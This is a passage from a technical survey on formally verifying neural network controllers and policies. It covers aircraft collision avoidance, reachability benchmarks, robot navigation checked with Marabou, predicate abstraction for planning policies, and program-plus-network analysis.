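Some counterexamples are practically unavoidable. The region where only a climb works and the region where only a descent works can meet at a single point, and the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point to pass, which no trained network will do everywhere. Julian and colleagues suggest checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable. A counterexample is also not necessarily a collision, because the method assumes the worst about the pilot's response. It also assumes that an intruder, once within horizontal range, never leaves it, since the networks do not receive the closing speed. Other assumptions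 are optimistic. The aircraft follows advisories immediately, and the formula for its path has no term for an intruder that starts to climb or descend.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried a similar approach on a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained it on a game in which two aircraft approach each other at constant speed and the intruder tries to intercept. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical, meaning that the right action would preserve safety and a wrong one might not. The SMT solver Z3 proved 21,400 of these (12%) safe and found counterexamples in more than 90% of the rest. A single bad point fails a cube, so these results make the policy look worse than it is. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a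 critical cube.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a more general version. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe for unlimited time. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits gentler actions only under certain conditions. The method turns the envelope into a query about a single decision by the network, and if the network passes, it is also safe for unlimited time. These queries often contain products of variables, so the tool breaks them into linear queries without losing completeness. On a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, Teuber and colleagues proved unlimited-time safety in some scenarios and listed all the failing regions in others. The method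 requires a proved envelope, which researchers have worked out for aircraft that climb and descend but not for many other planning tasks.

### Following all encounters forwards

A tool can check a whole encounter by computing, step by step, all the states the aircraft could reach. Julian and Kochenderfer used Reluplex and a similar verifier, ReluVal, to bound what the collision avoidance networks could advise, then calculated where the aircraft could be a second later. They proved that smaller VerticalCAS networks, with 125 ReLUs each, prevent near collisions with an intruder in level flight. They also proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a set of 40 networks for turn advisories, assuming both aircraft fly at fixed speeds. When they allowed a wider range of accelerations and turn rates, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

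The overestimate added at each step can compound quickly. Suppose a tool encloses the possible positions of an aircraft in an upright square, and the next step rotates them by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the rotated one is √2 times as wide. After ten such steps, the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the true set, which has not grown. With a turn of 3 degrees per second, the enclosure grows by about 5% a second, which makes it about 20 times as wide after a minute. Actual tools use better shapes than squares, so their enclosures usually grow more slowly. A larger set is also more likely to straddle the border between two advisories, and then the tool has to follow both.

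Some of the error comes from analysing the network and the vehicle in turn. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) analysed them as one system in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, and on a cruise-control task they obtained much smaller reachable sets than a rival tool that analysed them in turn. Exact methods avoid the error entirely, but the number of pieces they must track can grow quickly. Vincent and Schwager computed exact reachable sets for a learned pendulum model over 50 steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

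ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, tests tools on networks in feedback loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools on twelve benchmarks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons. Five of the benchmarks show how the outcome varies:

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions and time span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
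| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 in 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Simple aircraft model | 12 | 20 in 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 in 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 in 40 s | No tool proved it |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 in 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |

The number of state variables does not predict which benchmarks are hard. The tool CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds. The docking task has a third as many variables, but CORA's reachable set for it grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking task's non-linear requirement. They suspect the cart is hard because of its frequent decisions, each of which adds some error. CORA succeeded on the cart only after the starting range of every variable was cut to 40% of its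 original size, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Splitting the starting set reduces the error but takes time. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes.

The delay between a controller's decisions can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a pendulum meets a requirement when its controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation.

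The benchmarks also include VerticalCAS, which is checked over ten decisions. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four rates. When the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, the tools proved the requirement for a descent of 19.5 feet per second and refuted it for 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5. Each verdict took less than half a second, but each proof covers only a four-foot range of starting altitudes.

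The refutations are also weaker than they look. The benchmark requires 100 feet of vertical separation at every step, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. At 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb in the model cannot keep the aircraft 100 feet apart for the first two seconds, so no network could have passed.

### Working backwards from collisions

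*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the ACAS Xu networks free of collisions from every starting state. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof over the full range of speeds and angles. They began with the collisions and searched for encounters that could lead to them:

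1. Divide all collision states into small pieces by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate, positions and velocity components change linearly, so this step is exact.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the points where a network would have issued the advisory in question.
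4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, an encounter leads from a legitimate start to a collision.

Step 3 only runs the networks and doesn't reason about their ReLUs, so it works for a network of any size or type, provided there are few inputs. However, a proof covers only the system with rounded inputs, not the original. Failures do apply to the original system, because Bak and Tran replayed each suspected collision on the original networks and refined the grid if the collision did not occur.

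The search assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, but the search still found real counterexamples, usually in under a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

In one of them, an aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, starting 61,462 feet away at the same altitude. The system advises "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds, then keeps the aircraft turning right for the remaining 54 seconds, until the two are 254 feet apart. The starting positions and velocities imply that the system caused the collision, because without any turn the intruder would have crossed behind the aircraft and overtaken it on the right, about 4,250 feet away.

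In another case the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random testing would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

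They did prove that the system with rounded inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS, the backward method took 61 seconds, while the earlier forward analysis took 227 processor hours. But the earlier analysis also allowed for inexact turns and a manoeuvring intruder, so the comparison favours the newer method. All of these results are for an early prototype, not the system that aircraft will carry.

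The collisions do not contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues, which cover single advisories of the same prototype. A rule about an intruder directly ahead does not apply to one that approaches from behind, and even a rule that does apply may not keep the aircraft apart. In a third counterexample, the system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range and at every later decision, yet the aircraft came within 309 feet of each other. Every one of those decisions would have passed a check that only required a turn. One-decision proofs can rule out collisions only if engineers derive the requirement from the way the aircraft move, as with the safeable regions, rather than from a list of advisories that seem sensible.

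## A mobile robot that chooses its moves from laser distances

The aircraft proofs rely on equations that give the next situation from the current one. Nobody can write such equations for the sensors of a robot in an unfamiliar building, because the next measurement depends on unmapped walls and furniture. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked 780 small policies that steer a robot under these conditions.

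The robot, a Turtlebot 3, is less than 20 cm long, wide and high. Seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, measure distances of up to one metre across the half-circle in front of it. The policy network has nine inputs: these seven distances, plus the distance and angle to a target. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and 483 parameters in total. Its three outputs are scores for moving forward 5 cm, turning left 30 degrees and turning right 30 degrees. Earlier work on the same task used 64 neurons per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues found that the smaller network did about as well, and chose it because it would be quicker to verify.

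They trained the policies with three common reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. The reward at each step was three times the reduction in distance to the target, minus 0.001, with a final bonus of 1 for reaching the target or a penalty of 1 for a collision. They kept 260 policies from each algorithm (52 random seeds, each with five lengths of training). All of these had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so this rate gave little reason to prefer one over another.

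### Collisions and loops as queries

Amir and colleagues wrote six requirements and checked each policy against all of them with Marabou, which made 4,680 queries. Three requirements forbid the robot to move forward into an obstacle when it has room to turn. For an obstacle straight ahead, the query is:

- X: the middle beam reads 0.135 to 0.185 m, the other six read 0.2 to 1 m, the target is at any angle, and its distance is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1
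- Y: the score for forward exceeds each of the other two scores by more than a margin γ

The other two collision queries put the obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right. Amir and colleagues set the margin γ separately for each training algorithm, at a value larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in sample runs. A counterexample is therefore a case where the wrong move scores well above the others. A policy that drives into an obstacle still passes if that move wins by a smaller margin, so a "proof" here rules out only the clear mistakes.

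The other three requirements concern progress. Ideally, a query would check that the robot always reaches its target, but nobody can write that query without a map. Amir and colleagues instead looked for cases where the robot turns in place forever, either alternating between right and left or going all the way round in one direction.

A loop involves several decisions, so its query links several copies of the network. The robot's design makes the linking easy because the angle between neighbouring beams equals the angle of a turn. If the seven distances from left to right are l₁, …, l₇ and the robot turns right, the next seven are l₂, …, l₈. Only l₈ is new. The alternating loop then needs two copies:

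- With inputs l₁, …, l₇, target angle a and target distance d, the policy turns right.
- With inputs l₂, …, l₈, an angle that differs from a by one twelfth of a full turn, and the same d, the policy turns left.

The left turn restores the original inputs, so a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action will turn right again and keep alternating between the two turns forever. The query for a full rotation contains twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs and 108 inputs in total. However, the robot measures distances in only twelve directions during the rotation, so twelve distances, one starting angle and one target distance determine all 108 inputs.

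This sliding rule assumes that nothing in the room moves and that each turn is exactly 30 degrees. It works only for turns, because after a step forward a beam may hit another part of an obstacle or miss it, and the new distance depends on the obstacle's shape. The loop queries therefore contain no forward steps, and the collision queries cover a single decision.

### Two policies out of 780

The table gives the number of policies that broke each requirement. The total is 260 unless Marabou left some queries unanswered.

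| Requirement | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| No collision to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| No collision to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| No alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| No endless left rotation | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| No endless right rotation | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

In total, 752 policies broke at least one collision requirement, and 778 broke at least one of the six requirements. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, met all six.

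Policies can fail these queries despite success rates of 96% or more, because a success rate is an average over the rooms used in training, while a single bad input anywhere in X fails a query. The verdicts also do not measure how often a policy would fail in use. Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions at random according to probabilities, but Amir and colleagues converted them to always take the most likely action. The original policies would usually escape an alternating loop eventually by chance. Amir and colleagues did confirm on a physical robot that policies flagged by the verifier collided or got stuck.

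Collision queries usually took seconds, alternating loops took minutes, and full rotations took hours. About 29% of the rotation queries reached the 12-hour limit. Marabou has since become faster. Wu and colleagues compared its second version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications, including the alternating loops. The second version was at least ten times faster on 263 of them.

A gradient attack can look for faults with less computation. It starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of the wrong action. Amir and colleagues' attack, with 40 adjustments per query, found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision faults that Marabou found. They started each attack only once, from the centre of the input box, so an attack with many starting points would probably have missed fewer. Even that attack could not have shown that the two surviving policies have no clear faults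 of these kinds.

To choose between the two remaining policies, Amir and colleagues measured how cautious each was. They used Marabou to check whether a policy could ever move forward with an obstacle at a given distance ahead, and narrowed that distance down to the nearest centimetre. One policy never moved forward with an obstacle closer than about 0.42 m, while the limit for the other was 0.88 m. The less cautious policy is the better choice because it can take shorter routes and reach targets near obstacles.

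Amir and colleagues used the same queries to show that further training can undo a good property. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, a policy avoided endless rotation but a version with more training did not.

### Readings that no real room would produce

Each collision query lets the beams vary independently. With seven beams, any combination of distances is possible, because a thin post on each beam could produce it. But some counterexamples may need an arrangement of posts that no building contains. The problem is worse with denser sensors. With about 300 beams around a full circle, neighbouring beams are only 2 cm apart at one metre, and an arbitrary set of readings would need a needle on each beam.

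If a requirement is proved for the whole box, it holds for every real room whose readings lie in the box, even though the box also contains impossible readings. A counterexample may be one of those impossible readings, so someone has to judge whether it is plausible or rebuild it with real obstacles. A good policy can also fail verification only because of impossible readings, so some of the 752 policies with collision faults may be safe in every room they would ever enter.

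The boxes also leave out some ordinary positions, such as facing a wide, flat wall. If the wall is straight ahead at distance d, the beams 30 degrees to either side read d/cos 30°, or about 1.15d. At 15 cm from the wall, they read about 17 cm. The query for an obstacle ahead requires these side beams to read at least 20 cm, and the queries for obstacles to the left and right require the middle beam to read at least 20 cm. None of the three queries therefore covers this position, although the robot can reach it with one permitted step from 20 cm away. From there, a policy that passed all three could still step forward into the wall.

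### What a map adds

In a known room, a robot's position determines every laser reading. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses this to replace the box of readings with only those the room can produce. The robot moves among obstacles with straight edges and always faces the same way, as a drone can. Its next state is a linear function of its current state and the network's output.

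Suppose a wall runs along the line y = 5 and a beam points 45 degrees up and to the right. From a position (p, q), the beam hits the wall at a point 5 − q further right and 5 − q further up, so the reading is linear in the position. It stays linear as long as the beam hits the same wall. The reading can jump only where the beam passes a corner, so Sun and colleagues drew a line backwards from every corner along every beam direction. These lines divide the room into regions within which every reading is linear in the position. The method then has three steps:

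1. Assume that the robot can move from any region to any other in one step.
2. For each pair of regions, check whether the network could really produce that move, and delete the move if it could not. Every constraint in this query is linear except the ReLUs, so a Reluplex-type solver could answer it. Sun and colleagues used a similar solver of their own.
3. Mark all regions that touch an obstacle as unsafe. Then mark every region from which a remaining move leads to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

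A robot that starts in any unmarked region avoids the obstacles indefinitely. The method may also mark some safe regions, because it can link a move that ends in one part of a region to a move that starts only from another part of it.

Dividing the room into regions is quick. It took 0.02 seconds with eight beams and eight corners, which gave 111 regions, and 87 seconds with 298 beams and twelve corners, which gave 142,487. Analysing the network takes much longer. Sun and colleagues first listed, one region at a time, the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs possible there. For a network of 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion conceivable patterns could occur in the region they tested, and finding them took under three seconds. For a network with two layers of 40 neurons, the work took between 54 and 216 seconds per region.

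At an average of about two minutes per region, one processor would need roughly four hours for 111 regions and about seven months for 142,487, although smaller regions should be quicker and many processors could share the work. Deeper networks were also harder to verify. A single region took three and a half hours for a network with 62 neurons in three layers, but 43 seconds for one with 102 neurons in a single layer. Preparing the list of patterns beforehand speeds up step 2. The solver needed between 0.1 and 194 seconds with the list, but without it timed out after an hour on most of the networks tested.

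Besides excluding impossible readings, the map gives the laser readings after any move, including a step forward. This makes a closed-loop proof possible, whereas Amir and colleagues could check only turns on the spot. The proof holds only for the room as mapped, so moving a table invalidates it.

The two designs could in principle be combined. If a robot turns only in steps of 30 degrees and its beams are 30 degrees apart, it always measures along the same twelve directions, so one division of the room would work for all its headings. However, the distance and angle to the target are not linear in the robot's position and would have to be approximated.

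A map can also keep laser readings out of the network. In *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a simulated Turtlebot compares its laser readings with a map to work out its two position coordinates and its heading, and the policy receives only those three numbers. The network has two layers of 64 ReLUs. Five times a second, a verifier computes where the policy could take the robot next, and a backup controller takes over if that area overlaps an obstacle. The verifier therefore never considers impossible laser readings, but its result depends on the position estimate, which the method treats as exact.

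### Measuring how much of the input range fails

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a policy that fails at one point in X and a policy that fails across half of X, so it is a poor basis for comparing 778 failures. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proposed counting the inputs that violate a requirement. They showed that exact counting is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems and at least as hard as finding a single counterexample. They also gave a faster method that estimates the count by random sampling, with an error bound proven to hold with a chosen probability.

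Later methods also locate the failing inputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, which samples inputs, uses decision trees to divide the input range into regions, and samples again within each region to check that nearly every point there fails. The survey by Marzari and colleagues reports that, on a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to recover 90% of the failing inputs, with an error of 0.3%. PREMAP, which uses bound propagation, took 656 seconds to recover 79%, but with no error. On two simpler control tasks, RF-ProVe was slower than an earlier sampling method.

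Engineers can use the failing regions to decide where a policy needs more training, or to correct it while it runs. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) removes the failing regions it finds from the set of states the robot may enter, then adjusts the policy's actions to keep the robot inside the reduced set. Any failing region that the sampling missed stays in that set, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. These methods measure volume within X, so a large failing region may consist mostly of readings that no real room would produce.

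Policies with memory raise the same difficulty in another form. A robot that sees only what is in front of it can navigate better if its network carries information from one step to the next. A query about such a network must cover its possible memory states as well as its sensor readings, but only some memory states can occur as the robot moves. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods also include states that cannot occur, and so return counterexamples that could never happen. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates failure rates for policies of this kind that navigate on small grids. The estimates, which come with a stated error and confidence but are not proofs, were about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid, 13% on 8 × 8 and under 1% on 16 × 16.

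Formal proofs for navigation still depend on small networks. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a policy's outputs when its observations are wrong by up to a fixed amount. Approximation errors build up as the network grows, so the researchers chose a small one to keep verification feasible, as Amir and colleagues did.

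## Learned policies for planning problems with a written model

In classical planning, a branch of AI, a written model gives the exact result of every action. The model lists the state variables, the available actions and the goal. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be allowed, and an effect, which sets the new values of the variables. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, the variables record where each block stands, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A conventional planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

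A trained policy network can replace the search. At each step, it takes the state variables as inputs and chooses one action with a single quick calculation, whereas a search may have to examine millions of states. But the network's choices are not guaranteed to avoid trouble several steps later.

A verifier can use the written model to work out those later steps, which it could not do for the robot in an unmapped building. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, did this for ReLU policies in problems whose variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges and whose preconditions and effects are linear. They checked whether the policy can ever lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe one. An action may have several possible outcomes, such as a move that succeeds or fails, and a proof of safety has to cover all of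 them.

Listing every state the policy can reach would answer this, but there may be far too many to list. A single query can link copies of the network, as for the robot's turning loops, but it covers only a fixed number of decisions.

### Groups of states

Vinzent and colleagues instead adapted predicate abstraction, a technique from software verification. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state, such as "the load is at least 3 tonnes". States with the same answers to all the predicates form a group. The method draws an arrow from group A to group B if there is a state s in A and an action such that

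- s satisfies the action's precondition,
- the action's effect takes s into B, and
- the policy chooses that action in s.

Every step the policy can take has an arrow, so if no path of arrows leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe however long it runs. But a path from a start group to an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because the arrow into a group and the arrow out of it can depend on different states in that group.

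In 2022 a person had to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step by using each false alarm to find new predicates.

In an invented example of the procedure, a van carries y tonnes, where y is a whole number from 0 to 4, and starts empty. Loading adds 2 tonnes and requires y ≤ 2. Delivering empties the van and requires y ≥ 1. A load of 3 tonnes or more is unsafe because the van has to cross a weak bridge. The network gives loading the score ReLU(2 − y) and delivering the constant score 0.5, so the policy loads at 0 or 1 tonnes and delivers at 2 or more.

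1. Start with the predicate "y ≥ 3", which gives the groups {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}. At 1 tonne the policy loads and reaches 3, so an arrow joins the start group to the unsafe one. The alarm is false, since the van starts at 0 and loading takes it to 2. Loading leads to 3 or more only if y + 2 ≥ 3, so the method adds the predicate "y ≥ 1".
2. The groups are now {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Loading leads from {0} to {1, 2}, and also from {1, 2} to {3, 4}, because the policy still loads at 1 tonne. The new alarm is "load twice". The van's rules would allow this, taking it from 0 to 2 to 4, but at 2 tonnes the policy delivers. The method adds "y ≥ 2" to separate the state where the policy loads from the state the van is really in.
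3. The groups are {0}, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. The policy loads from {0} to {2} and delivers from {2} to {0}. No path reaches {3, 4}, so the van is never overloaded, however many deliveries it makes.

The false alarm in step 1 came from the van's rules, and ordinary predicate abstraction could already fix that kind. The one in step 2 came from the network's choice. Ideally, the new predicate would describe exactly where the network switches from one action to another, but this border can be complicated, so Vinzent and colleagues approximate it with bounds on single variables, which takes more rounds of refinement. They proved that, given enough time, the procedure always ends with a proof or a real counterexample.

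### Where the method needs a network solver

The tool checks each possible arrow with a query about a single decision. The input set X contains the states of A in which the action is allowed and leads to B, and Y contains the outputs that give this action the highest score. All these conditions are linear, so a Reluplex-type solver, in this case Marabou, can answer the query with one copy of the network.

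A large problem has many possible arrows, so the tool tries faster tests first. It uses the general SMT solver Z3, ignoring the network, to check whether the action's precondition can hold anywhere in A, and then whether the action can lead from A to B. In the van example, delivering always leaves the van empty, so the tool can discard every delivery arrow that ends in {3, 4}.

If these tests don't rule out an arrow, the tool calls Marabou, which treats the state variables as real numbers. In step 2 of the example, Marabou might report that the policy loads at 1.2 tonnes. The tool would then repeat the query with y ≤ 1 and with y ≥ 2, and the first query gives the valid answer y = 1. If Marabou finds no real-valued solution, there is no arrow.

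These repeated calls were essential. When Vinzent and colleagues gave Z3 the whole network instead, it finished on only a few of their test problems. They also tried first checking whether the network chooses a given action anywhere in A, because if it doesn't, that rules out all of the action's arrows at once. This check sometimes took more time than it saved, and they left it out of their main experiments.

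### Blocks, tiles and trucks

The test problems are small puzzles with an added safety requirement. In Blocksworld, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame, certain tile positions are unsafe. In both puzzles, a move may fail, and each failure raises a counter for that block or tile. Only some policies take these counters into account. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Each policy is trained by reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs.

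The 2022 experiments show why the choice of predicates matters. Having few predicates makes the groups large and each network query hard, while adding more makes the number of groups grow rapidly. The best results for Blocksworld came when the predicates captured everything except the cost counters, and the tool then proved all start groups safe. Verifying a fixed policy can take less computation than analysing the model alone, because a policy visits only some of the states that the rules allow.

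The next table gives the results from 2023, when Vinzent and colleagues let the tool find its own predicates. The limits were 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. A "fault" is a real path to an unsafe state.

| Problem | 16 ReLUs per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | Proved, 9 s | Proved, 13 s | Proved, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | Proved, 4 min | Proved, 5 min | Proved, 1.6 h |
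| 8 blocks, costs ignored | Proved, 8.1 h | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | Fault, 5 min | Proved, 11.1 h | Proved, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, costs used | Proved, 6 min | Proved, 10 min | Proved, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, costs used | Proved, 40 min | Proved, 22 min | Unsolved |
| 8 blocks, costs used | Fault, 3 min | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| 8-puzzle, costs used | Fault, 2.2 h | Unsolved | Unsolved |
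| Transport | Fault, 1 s | Fault, 64 s | Fault, 1 s |

The tool proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found faults in six and left seven unsolved. For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general verification tool, and tried six of its methods. None proved any policy safe. They found all six faults, three of them faster than the new tool, but no fault was more than four steps from the start.

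The largest of these networks has 128 ReLUs, fewer than half as many as a single ACAS Xu network. Verification is difficult because the network has to be combined with a large number of states. For the smallest networks that ignore costs, verification took 9 seconds and 19 predicates with four blocks, 4 minutes and 40 predicates with six, and 8 hours and 64 predicates with eight. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although the two 8-puzzle proofs needed more than 120.

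The tool first explores the groups that match the unsafe condition on the most predicates. On the 8-block policy with a fault, this order cut the time from eight hours to under three minutes.

Listing all the states is a better baseline than these results suggest. In 2022 it ran out of memory on every problem except Racetrack, a simplified driving task, where it checked each policy in under a second. But the 8-puzzle has only 362,880 tile arrangements, so the cost counters presumably used up the memory. If a policy ignores the counters, an engineer could probably delete them from the model and check every arrangement in far less than 11 hours. Predicate abstraction is more useful when nobody knows in advance which variables can be dropped.

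### Policies that are safe because they get stuck

In these experiments, a policy stopped when it chose a forbidden action, so it could not go on to reach an unsafe state. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) changed the rule so that the policy takes the highest-scoring allowed action. Both 8-puzzle policies with a proof in the table were unsafe under this rule, so they had passed only because they stopped.

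The new rule makes each query harder because the choice of action now depends on which other actions are allowed. For every competing action, the solver has to handle both the case where the action scores lower and the case where its precondition fails. A simple implementation solved only the smallest problems. Improvements to the encoding made the implementation up to a thousand times faster, but on Blocksworld it still solved four fewer cases than the tool without the rule.

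Vinzent and Hoffmann also stopped counting unsafe states that a policy reaches only after the goal. A policy still doesn't have to reach the goal to meet the requirement, so one that moves the same block back and forth forever may pass.

### Checking a program together with its network

The van example also shows why checking the network and the planning rules separately may not be enough. Loading at 1 or 2 tonnes would overload the van, so an engineer might require the network never to load at those weights. The network breaks this requirement at 1 tonne, a weight the van never has. The rules alone allow the van to load twice and reach 4 tonnes. Checking the network and the rules together shows that the van is safe.

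In a working system, the planning rules are often ordinary code. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), Christakis, Eniser and colleagues analysed a C program of about 400 lines together with the neural network it calls. The program plays Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid to a goal without hitting obstacles. A four-layer network with 14 inputs and 64 ReLUs per hidden layer picks one of nine accelerations, and the program then moves the car and checks for a crash. In some versions, the program also checks a few moves ahead and reverses the acceleration if they would lead to a crash, so the car's behaviour depends on the code as well as the network.

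In this method, a program analyser computes the possible positions and speeds and passes them to a network analyser, which returns the accelerations the network might select. The program analyser then uses these accelerations to update the positions and speeds, and the exchange repeats for up to 50 moves.

A proof can fail if this exchange loses precision about the network's possible outputs. Suppose the network can choose only direction 1 or direction 7. If the program analyser can store only a single range, it has to allow every direction from 1 to 7, and one of the extra directions may lead into a wall. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can keep separate ranges. They also had to handle the array that holds the map specially, because a rough approximation could put obstacles where there were none.

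They tested 26 variants, differing in the map, the quality of the network's training, the amount of random disturbance and the use of look-ahead. With well-trained networks and mild disturbance, they proved that the car reaches the goal without crashing from most starting positions on three maps. The analysis took 12 to 19 minutes per starting position on average, and analysing the network took only 16% to 30% of that time. When the program analyser had to assume that the network could return any output, it could prove neither that the car reached the goal nor that it avoided a crash.

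This approach works on the program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model, and it can prove that the car arrives. However, both analysers overestimate what can happen, so a failed proof doesn't mean the car is unsafe.

The test problem is also small, which weakens the case for the method. Christakis and colleagues argue that disturbances create too many possible runs to check one by one. But many of those runs pass through the same states, so a program that records which states it has visited could probably check these maps. Vinzent and colleagues dropped Racetrack from their 2023 experiments because listing its states was so easy.

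### Chance, new objects and errors in the model

A requirement that must hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely, can be impossible to meet. On a slippery Racetrack, for example, any acceleration may fail, and if all of them fail, the car crashes whatever the policy does. Vinzent and colleagues therefore left the slippery road out of their first experiments.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, assigned probabilities to the outcomes and checked whether the chance of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen bound. A single unsafe path is rarely enough to show that it doesn't. If the bound is 5%, two unsafe paths with probabilities of 3% and 4% together exceed it, but only if both begin in the same start state. The tool therefore collects unsafe paths until their combined probability exceeds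 the bound, and checks that they can all occur from one start state under the policy's real choices. By repeating this with different bounds, it can find upper and lower limits on the true probability. It obtained informative limits on probabilistic versions of the earlier puzzles, while general-purpose probabilistic tools solved almost nothing.

Simulation can handle random outcomes with less computation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that runs the policy many times in the written model and estimates how often the policy fails. The method needs the model but not the network's weights, and it gives a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

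A proof also covers only one set of objects. These networks have an input for each state variable, so adding a seventh block requires another network and another proof. Some planning researchers use graph neural networks, which can accept any number of objects, but Vinzent and colleagues listed support for them as future work in 2023. The solver is easier to replace. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies the same grouping method to policies made of decision trees, using a solver for trees instead of Marabou.

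The model must also describe the world correctly. If a load sometimes weighs 3 tonnes instead of 2, the van is overloaded after its first stop, even though the proof contains no mistake. The state given to the policy must also be exact, because a policy that receives the wrong weight may choose an action the proof does not cover. Both conditions are easier to meet when the state consists mostly of recorded facts, such as which pallet is in which bay, than when actions are physical movements whose results must be measured.

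## Driving planners built to be verifiable

No written model gives the exact result of an action on a public road, because other drivers choose their own actions. But engineers can make proofs much easier by choosing the right structure for the planner. They can give each manoeuvre its own small network, or train a second network, called a certificate, that turns a guarantee about a whole journey into checks on single decisions.

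### The trouble with one continuous network

*Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a car that turns left across the path of an oncoming car. The planner receives five numbers: the turning car's position and speed, the time, and the earliest and latest times the oncoming car might cross. It returns an acceleration every half second. The turning car enters the junction at position 0, and its path overlaps the oncoming car's between 4.5 m and 14 m. It must stay out of that stretch while the oncoming car crosses.

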